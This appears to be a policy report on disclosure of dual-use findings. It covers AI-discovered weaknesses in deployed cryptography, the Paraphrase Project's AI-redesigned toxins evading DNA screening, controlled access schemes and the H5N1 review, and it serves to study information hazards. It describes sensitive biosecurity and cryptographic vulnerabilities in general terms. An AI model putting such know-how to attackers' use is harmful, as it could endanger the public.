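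CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), with some constants left out. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises that expression from 2^64 to 2^81, while an attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

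These figures show only how fast the required computation grows. Even against the weakest versions of the two standards, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks on the standards need less computation and are still far out of reach. Moreover, stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add components but keep n at 256, so they do not grow in the way that favours the new attack.

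CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It still recommends moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. It advises people to use the highest security level they can, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise other designs. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also calls for variety and favours hash-based methods, which he thinks offer AI fewer patterns to exploit. He heads the company StarkWare and helped invent STARKs, a hash-based technology.

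Publication helped defenders here and gave attackers nothing they could use yet. Anthropic also reported finding no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. These negative results are useful to anyone choosing a system, and full secrecy would have hidden them.

Even two weeks of confidential review produced rumours. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) reports that Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said Anthropic had postponed the lattice papers twice while speculation spread online. The report is AI-written and is weak evidence by itself.

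### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

A separate discovery concerned cryptography already in use. On the day the lattice papers appeared, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a passage reporting Chen's fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

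Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA and two other agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the advice that night.

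Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a more alarming warning in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details. He told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method with shorter keys.

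Bitcoin also uses elliptic curves to prove ownership. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported on 3 December that bitcoin's price had reached a two-year low. Hours after the warning, four wallets inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer address types. Neither event proves that anyone had an attack, but the wallets' owners may have decided not to wait for an explanation.

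The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid and did not concern the algorithms in Anthropic's lattice papers. He declined to name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

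Anthropic and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the discovery on 5 December, two days after the *Financial Times* linked them to it. In a joint statement, they said that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the American government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

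Many parties therefore already knew the secret, including two companies, the NSA, the British agency and at least one outside executive. The companies will not say when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the secret had lasted before the government warned anyone.

### What the warning gave away

People will not replace working cryptography without a reason, but giving one also helps attackers decide where to look. The NSA's warning became an attention hazard within hours. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the advice with the NSA's existing rules on the same day and concluded that the 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The NSA still accepted a larger curve, P-384, and RSA with long keys as stopgaps. He also inferred that the attack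 ran on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would not be a threat without a large quantum computer to run it.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so its advice would have looked much the same with or without a new attack. Other clues soon supported Valsorda's view. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, and Google's Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting keys that use this curve if they belong to certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. This decision protects Chrome's users, but it also lets everyone else see which curve worries Google.

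Cryptographers can call a curve "broken" even when nobody could carry out the attack. They expect an attack on P-256 to take about 2^128 steps, and they would call the curve broken if someone found one that took 2^100, which is still too many. int08h lists other things that outsiders would need to know, such as what the attacker must have to begin with. An attack that requires many signatures from one device is much less alarming than one that needs only the public key.

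An attacker who learns the name of a curve still has a lot of mathematics to do. But the two companies also revealed that AI models can find the weaknesses, so rivals know that a search is likely to succeed. Diffie and Hellman had no such encouragement, because GCHQ had kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret.

The vagueness also hurt defenders. Those who followed Prince's advice would replace RSA in a hurry, while those who followed Valsorda's would deal with the 256-bit curves first and might keep RSA for a while. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised that the NSA wanted such haste, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If officials had named the affected systems, organisations could have judged which risk was greater for them, though attackers would have had the same information.

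### How soon others might find them

Two laboratories made separate discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that others could make them too. The evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weakness, but they have not said that they did. Even if they did, they share advantages such as access to some of the strongest models in the world and the computing power to run them on hard problems. Rivals without these advantages may need much longer.

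Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, thinks that mathematical secrets no longer exist and that a Chinese model will find any such result within months to a year. The table gives the chance that nobody has found the weaknesses by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their own cryptography, and by the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. The calculation is based on the assumption that outsiders have the same chance of finding them each month from December 2026.

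| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Still secret at the end of June 2027 | Still secret at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 61% |
| 5% | 70% | 8% |
| 10% | 48% | 0.6% |

Wang's guess is close to a 10% chance each month. At that rate, secrecy gives the two companies about an even chance of finishing in time and almost no protection to anyone who waits until 2030. The American government also has a 2030 deadline, which an executive order moved up from 2035. The monthly chance is likely to rise as models improve, and theft could end the secret sooner.

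Martin reports Whitehouse's estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Martin also reports that reputable services and devices with automatic updates will protect their users without the users having to do anything. Old equipment that nobody can update will probably take the longest to protect.

Delay also protects signatures more than it protects encrypted messages. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the old key, so replacing the key in time removes the danger. But spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how, even if the sender has since changed systems. Delay helps those messages only by making them older when somebody reads them. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep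 for 75 years or more, whereas he does not much mind if someone reads his shopping history in 75 years.

Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015 at the latest. That year it dropped P-256 from its approved list, restored RSA and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on switching. The NSA cited progress in quantum computing, but Wang objects that quantum computers would threaten RSA too. If he is right, the agency kept the weakness secret for eleven years while the public went on using weak curves. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and Whitehouse called the discovery new.

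### Whether to search at all

Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that laboratories should keep looking for weaknesses. She supports responsible disclosure and accepts that defenders may need time before a discovery becomes public, but she distinguishes delaying disclosure from slowing research. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

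Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in continued research and public confidence in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her argument in their statement, have an interest in defending what they did. But the members of CIRG also welcome such research by AI companies, for reasons that don't depend on what anyone sells. If an adversary had found the weaknesses first, nobody would have warned the public.

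Restraint would not keep adversaries ignorant forever, but it might delay them. A finding can leak, a warning can start a race, and a thief who copies a laboratory's unreleased model gets a tool for finding more weaknesses. Research by the leading laboratories may therefore help adversaries discover weaknesses sooner. Whether that outweighs the benefit of an early warning depends on how soon attackers would have had the knowledge anyway and how many people respond to the warning by switching to a safer system.

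The case for forgoing the research is strongest when no replacement exists for what it might break. If an AI found a way to break every known kind of public-key cryptography, a warning would frighten people and leave them little they could do. Chen's instruction at OpenAI makes some sense as a precaution against that outcome, because it covered both the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves and the lattice problems behind their replacements. But in this case the replacements had been ready since 2024, and many organisations were treating the deadlines for adopting them as optional.

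Deciding which mathematics to avoid is also difficult. Chen's list included Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true, which matters throughout computer science. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the same problem. In October, OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results had already worried leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. A rule that kept AI away from everything useful for breaking codes would cover a large part of mathematics.

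In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) opposes such a rule and criticises the secrecy. He thinks telling AI laboratories to stop cryptographic research is unwise and would not work, though he cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made them stop and has proposed rules for future research. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to explain the problem. He writes that people panic without solid information, and that carrying out major upgrades in a panic is expensive.

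Under his proposal, independent experts could confirm which systems need replacing first, much as CIRG did for the lattice papers, and no one would have to publish the attack. More people would know a secret that has already begun to leak, but the warning would be more useful. Refusing to confirm the name P-256 probably protects little once it is already circulating.

### When withholding has worked

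Withholding has worked best when defenders could act without knowing the whole secret. IBM could build a stronger cipher without telling its users why it was stronger, and people can install the post-quantum standards without seeing the attack on the old ones. HAWK's designers needed the details, but they were a small group and Anthropic could tell them privately. GPT-2 had no comparable fix, so nine months of delay produced some useful studies but no real defence.

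For knowledge to stay secret, the people able to discover it must also be few or willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie's refusal ended the 1939 agreement, but Breit's committee could rely on American journals and the wartime loyalty of their contributors. GCHQ had fewer potential rivals than an AI company has now, and those rivals still caught up within a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI can coordinate with each other and with the American government, but not with everyone who may soon have a similar model.

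Secrecy can be temporary if those withholding the knowledge know what they are waiting for. PHP's maintainers were waiting for a patch, and Anthropic waited two weeks for outside cryptographers to examine its lattice results. For the weaknesses in current cryptography, the natural time to publish would be after most important systems have switched away from it, when publication could help mathematicians more than attackers. Old recorded messages would still be at risk, so the decision would not be automatic. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a date for replacing their own systems, but not for publishing what they found.

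## Controlled access to hazardous findings

Once defenders have fixed a weakness, the people who found it still have to decide what to do with the details. Other researchers need them to check the work and improve the fix, but an attacker could use them too. The Paraphrase Project, the study of redesigned toxins that Horvitz led at Microsoft, is the most developed attempt to share such details with researchers while keeping them from attackers. In his 2017 editorial, Horvitz had recommended learning to handle dangerous knowledge, which this project required him to do.

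### A gap in DNA screening

A biologist who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company checks who the customer is and runs the order through screening software, which looks mainly for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools make this check less reliable because they can propose an unfamiliar sequence that may have the same function as a known one. This is like paraphrasing a sentence, which is how the project got its name.

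In autumn 2023 Horvitz was organising a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case for the participants. As he explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, he and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at Microsoft, started by asking whether current AI tools could redesign toxic proteins to escape the screening software while keeping their structure and perhaps their function. They also asked whether, if so, the team could work quickly and quietly with the people responsible for that software to fix it.

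They worked entirely on computers. They began with thousands of variants of ricin and asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. Nearly all the variants passed. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, recalls in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin went through it "like a hot knife through butter". Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023.

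One toxin could have been a special case, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins. James Diggans of Twist says in a Microsoft Research podcast that 62 were toxins, mostly under export controls, and 10 came from viruses. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of variants at more than 75,000. The screening tools' performance varied widely before the patches, and Wittmann says some flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2 October 2025) found that patches greatly improved detection of those variants. A 2026 review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, reports a detection rate of 97% after the patch.

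Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous. "Most likely to work" means that a program predicted a shape close to the original protein's, which is a reasonable clue but not a test. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that the treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. The study therefore proved that the software had a gap, but not that anyone could have got a working weapon through it.

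### Ten months of quiet repair

Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the first report to the workshop and told Horvitz he probably did not want to distribute it. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team chose coordinated disclosure, the approach computer emergency response teams use for a "zero-day", a flaw defenders do not yet know about.

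Beal and his colleagues first had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided they could include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Secrecy gave little protection against such people, and some of them could help. But Beal saw no reason to "offer an open door to people on the outside".

Wittmann says that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. Most of the ten months of confidential work went into testing whether the patches would catch redesigned versions of other proteins, and improving them where they did not. In about July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, about the weakness and where to get the updated software.

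The disclosure went more smoothly than that of the PHP flaws, but keeping quiet for months was still risky, because the design tools were freely available and someone else could have made the same discovery at any time. The early patch justified the risk by giving some protection while the larger study continued.

### Two years of deciding what to say

Publishing took much longer than patching. Wittmann says the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it.

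The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, recalls that some people felt strongly that researchers should never share such information, because an engineered pandemic could be so catastrophic. Others insisted that nobody could build defences without it.

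The team's December 2024 preprint left out a good deal of information. *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. This did not surprise Horvitz, who told The Tech that the team wanted to prevent malicious people from replicating the work. The journal and the team were both right. Rewording the paper could not solve the problem, because any method section clear enough for honest readers would also help malicious ones reproduce the study.

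The team made progress by asking, for each piece of information, what harm somebody might do with it and whether publication would make that harm any easier than open tools already did. This is a test of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to measure for AI models. It led the team to publish more, and Alexanian says the final version restored much of what the preprint had left out. She adds that protein designers had found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, because those often contained little data.

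Three kinds of material failed the test:

- **The redesigned sequences.** A skilled person could generate similar ones, but a ready-made set would save some work.
- **The sequences with their screening results.** These show which variants each program missed, so they would help an attacker considerably more.
- **The code.** Researchers need it to repeat the study or build better screening software, but it would also save an attacker the trouble of assembling the whole process.

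### How the access scheme works

Anyone who wants this material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews the request. Successful applicants must sign an agreement suited to the material, including non-disclosure terms, before they receive it.

The checks resemble those DNA companies already make on customers. Alexanian describes the approach as looking for "what gets you out" rather than what gets you in. Applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS sends rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they think IBBIS is mistaken.

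The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and to transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity, an idea Horvitz took from his One Hundred Year Study at Stanford. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and as far as Horvitz knows, it was the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for handling an information hazard.

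The rules have two weak points. First, Microsoft's account does not specify what evidence would show that the risk had subsided, or when anyone must look for it. Navaie would treat a missing date or condition as grounds for refusing a restriction. The omission is more serious because the endowment is permanent, so a lack of money will never force anyone to reconsider. Second, IBBIS is not a fully independent gatekeeper, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper. That is probably unavoidable in a field with so few specialists, but it is a reason to include reviewers from elsewhere on the committee.

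### What the patched software still misses

If the patched software flags 97% of redesigned sequences, 3% still pass. A person ordering these variants at random would, on average, have about 32 orders flagged before one got through, and would not know whether that one worked. Each flagged order gives the company a chance to ask questions. Someone with a list of the variants that pass could avoid being flagged, which is why the screening results are more sensitive than the sequences alone.

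The variants that pass may also be the least likely to be toxic. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins for toxins. The study suggested that the design tools it tested might not be able to change a protein enough to escape the patched software while keeping it working. This is the best available answer to Casadevall's objection, though it depends on the stand-ins behaving like toxins.

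The same paper, published in July 2026, tests whether the patched programs can recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their sequences. Two of the four did so reliably without further changes, exceeding the requirements of the American government's 2024 screening framework. Another program missed too many pieces, and the remaining one raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions from the same two providers did better. These results are encouraging, but the test used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four programs had already flagged from their full sequences, so it gives no information about most of the variants that the patch misses.

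Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Current tools seem largely unable to produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. If later tools can, screening software will have no similar known sequence to compare a new protein with, so it will need to predict what the protein does. Researchers have begun to build software that does this, but none of it is ready for use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also called predicting hazardous proteins that do not yet exist a significant future challenge. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when it was published.

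A software patch also leaves the rest of a company's procedures unchanged. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, a 2026 policy paper, describes gaps in how DNA companies check orders and customers. Better recognition of redesigned toxins would not close those gaps. Diggans finds some comfort in how rare attempts at misuse seem to be. In ten years, Twist referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement. But that figure includes only orders that somebody noticed, and even rare attempts are worrying when the weapons might kill a great many people.

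### Who gets in, and what it costs

Neither Microsoft's accounts of the scheme nor the team's 2026 follow-up gives the number of applicants, the number IBBIS accepted or the waiting times. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the scheme works well, turns away people it should admit, or has hardly been used. Few applications could mean that few people need the data or that the process puts them off. Alexanian said at the launch that she hoped people who failed to get access would explain why. An annual count of requests and refusals, with the reasons for refusal, would let others judge the scheme too, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

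The best evidence on running costs comes from Carter and Butchello (2026), *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. One case study describes an unnamed small organisation whose tool and data match those of the Paraphrase Project. It had already spent much staff time on the scheme, and it expected each new applicant to take more. It also expected legal fees for the agreements and for dealing with export controls, and had no established guidance on how strict to be at each tier.

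Microsoft could pay for all this, but a university group that stumbles on a similar problem probably could not. The group's most knowledgeable member may also be a student who leaves next year. Carter and Butchello report that American national laboratories, by contrast, had no trouble with staff, computers or legal advice. If every hazardous finding needs its own gatekeeper, controlled access will be available mainly to rich institutions, and everyone else will have to choose between publishing and keeping quiet. Shared gatekeepers would help, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

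Controlled access also burdens applicants. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at new or poor ones, especially in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a human reviewer, not just automated checks, to assess the information applicants provide. Carter and Butchello also heard that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding or being intimidated because of their research interests.

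Replication also suffers, though less than it would under complete secrecy. Any qualified critic can apply for the code and data, which improves on the version that *Science* rejected. But some access agreements may prevent a critic who finds a mistake from publishing the sequences that prove it. All twelve researchers who wrote the *Science* paper also wrote the main follow-up so far, the July 2026 study, with one newcomer. Several of them work for companies that make or use the software under test, though to their credit they reported their own tools' failures. Independent researchers should still repeat the work, and the scheme will be justified once some of them do.

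### Leaks and publicity

A non-disclosure agreement gives a recipient a reason to be careful and gives IBBIS grounds for a complaint if they are not, but it cannot retrieve a leaked file. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the material, whether through malice, carelessness or theft, giving it to 50 people would create about a 40% chance of at least one leak. With a 0.1% chance each, the risk would be about 5%. Careful vetting and limiting the number of copies therefore both matter a good deal. Access tiers help limit copies, because someone who needs only the sequences never receives the screening results.

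IBBIS could reduce the number of copies further by testing outsiders' screening software itself and returning only an overall score. That would suit a company that wants to know how good its program is, but not a scientist who wants to understand why it fails. Carter and Butchello describe a stricter arrangement at an American national laboratory, which never gives anyone else its detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the United States. Government agencies that need an answer ask the laboratory to run the model and brief them on the results. This leaves the laboratory with few places to publish, because most journals require open access to the model. The heavy computation also limits how often anyone can use the model.

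A leak from IBBIS would be serious but probably not disastrous. An attacker could obtain most of the material in other ways, so the leak would mainly save them effort, and the old screening results describe software that companies have since replaced. Results for the patched programs are more sensitive and will remain so until the next patch.

The announcement created an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described, because newspapers and broadcasters reported that AI could get dangerous DNA past the companies' checks. The idea was not entirely new. A few years earlier, another team had reported that an AI system proposed 40,000 molecules with the properties of nerve agents in under six hours. That team withheld the structures and published the story as a warning, so anyone thinking about AI and poisons already had a prominent example. The same headlines would have been much more dangerous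 in October 2023, but by October 2025 the screening companies had had the patch for more than a year. The publicity therefore mostly drew attention to a gap that was nearly closed, and it gave any company that had not updated its software a strong reason to do so.

### Controlled access to tools and data

The Paraphrase scheme protects the results of one study. Carter and Butchello propose a similar scheme for the AI tools that biologists use every day, most of which pose little risk. Their framework sorts tools into four levels and distinguishes between giving someone a full copy and letting them use the tool on its developer's computers.

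| Risk level | Example | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in the laboratory | People with a checked identity and affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same people, if they also have a reason to use the tool | People with a checked identity and affiliation |
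| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data about their variants | The same people, if they also have a specific project that requires it | People who also have a reason to use the tool |

The checks become stricter as the risk rises. An institutional email address may be enough for a low-risk tool, while a full copy of a high-risk one requires proof of identity, evidence of scientific work, and documents or a colleague to confirm the project. DNA companies often demand even more for a worrying order, such as signed approval from a biosafety officer.

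Hosted use is the framework's best idea, because it can make access wider as well as safer. The developer stays in control, and users without powerful computers or programming skills can still get results. Google DeepMind already lets anyone use a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 online, but only academic and other non-commercial users may download the weights. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* (2026) sets out a stricter arrangement, in which users of its platform must apply to work with restricted keywords or sequences. Approval may take up to 30 days, which is tolerable for a planned study but not in the first weeks of an epidemic.

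Controlled access assumes that people who are refused a tool cannot build it themselves. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested that assumption by asking AI coding agents to recreate three biological AI tools from published descriptions, with the training resources supplied. The agents nearly matched the original performance of a protein-design tool and matched or beat a second tool's published results on one measure, but did not clearly succeed with the third. Giving them the full paper instead of only the abstract helped modestly with one tool and did not consistently help with the others. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the test with SecureBio, warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that this ability may undermine safeguards that depend on keeping a tool closed.

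The result weakens the case for guarding code, including the code from the Paraphrase Project, which combines tools that are already public. It weakens the case for guarding data less, because the researchers supplied the data the agents used. Biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI in 2026, argues for managing access to large new datasets about human pathogens before anyone trains models on them. Yassif thinks removing information that is already online would be futile and would harm the public health systems that rely on it. But most of the data that future models will need do not exist yet, so the people who produce them can still decide who gets them. It is unsettled how much biology such controls should cover. Restricting only data about human pathogens might leave gaps, but restricting much more would hinder a lot of harmless research.

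### Why the Paraphrase Project was a favourable case

The project had several advantages that work on other dual-use findings lacks. The defenders were few and easy to reach, because a handful of programs screen orders for much of the industry and the companies, though competitors, already had a security consortium. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026), in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, add that weaknesses in these programs tend to be shared. A gap can therefore expose many companies at once, though a single confidential warning can also help them all. The companies and software makers have since dealt with more than one such warning and are setting up a permanent group to handle them.

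A patch was also possible, and the first version took only a week or two. Most people who wanted to make one of the redesigned toxins would have to order DNA, which created a physical bottleneck. Both sides trusted IBBIS, Microsoft had the money to endow it, and the editors of *Science* were willing to change their usual practice. Without the patch, the case would look more like Kosinski and Wang's study of faces, where vetting readers could not have protected the people at risk.

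Even DNA screening may not keep these advantages. If a future team shows that AI can design working toxins unlike anything in nature, it will know which companies to warn, but they may have no software update that can detect those toxins. Controlled access would then have to protect the finding until someone invented a defence, and each person admitted in the meantime could leak it.

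## Who decides: dual-use review and its extension to AI

The Paraphrase team took a lot of outside advice but decided for itself what to study and what to withhold. Dual-use review gives other people a say in such choices. Reviewers check whether somebody could misuse the results, ideally before the work starts and again before publication.

### How biologists came to review dual-use research

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The next year an American team announced that it had built poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence. Hagendorff describes how such cases led to demands that journal editors reject or modify papers likely to do more harm than good.

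*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, through the biosafety committees that universities already had for recombinant DNA. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that year.

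Binding rules for federally funded research came much later, in 2012 for funders and 2014 for institutions. They covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. Review had four steps:

1. The researcher checked whether the project used a listed agent and might produce a listed effect.
2. A committee at the institution decided whether the work was dual-use research of concern.
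3. If it was, the committee weighed the risks and benefits and drew up a plan for reducing the risk. The plan might change the experiment, tighten security or limit what the paper would reveal.
4. The funder approved the plan, and the committee reviewed it every year.

The list made the first step quick because researchers know which organisms they work with. But it left out any organism that officials had not thought of.

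### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread in humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The American government had funded both studies but did not yet have general rules for dual-use review, so the board first saw the work as finished manuscripts.

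In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone make the virus. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* adds that selected scientists would have received the full versions. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals held the papers back. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals had agreed in principle to the cuts if the government developed a way to share the missing details. The government had no such system, and building one raised difficult legal questions.

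In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu experts, who heard unpublished data and favoured full publication. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, question the researchers and hear a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

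The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone make a dangerous virus in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to make the virus both highly lethal and airborne. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature also suggested that health officials could use the mutations to look for threatening strains. And the majority worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be hiding useful information.

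The six dissenters, however, thought Fouchier's virus spread through the air and appeared to be as lethal as the original, so his paper could help an attacker immediately. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Although the experts had the same manuscript and briefing, they disagreed mostly about facts, including whether the virus was dangerous.

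HealthDay (2012) reports that the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government also granted Fouchier the export licence he needed to send his paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with the key mutations included.

The delay of about half a year was useful because the reviewers learned things that changed their minds. But the outcome also depended on the lack of a system for controlled access. Without one, the December compromise was not really available in March, and both sides of the board urgently called for such a system. The board also wrote that reviewers should identify dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. By the time these manuscripts were ready, the viruses existed and people in several laboratories knew how to make them.

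### American policy in late 2026

The 2024 policy combined the rules for dual-use research of concern with separate rules for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They released the replacement almost 15 months later, on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

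The 2026 United States Government policy, which bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, no longer uses a list of agents. Researchers must now check work with any biological agent against seven possible effects and ask whether it could have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard. If the answer is "possibly", the project can get funding only after further review.

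The researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution first analyse the risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A new national review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The plan must ensure that the project never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas under the old rules it could let worrying research go ahead with precautions. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

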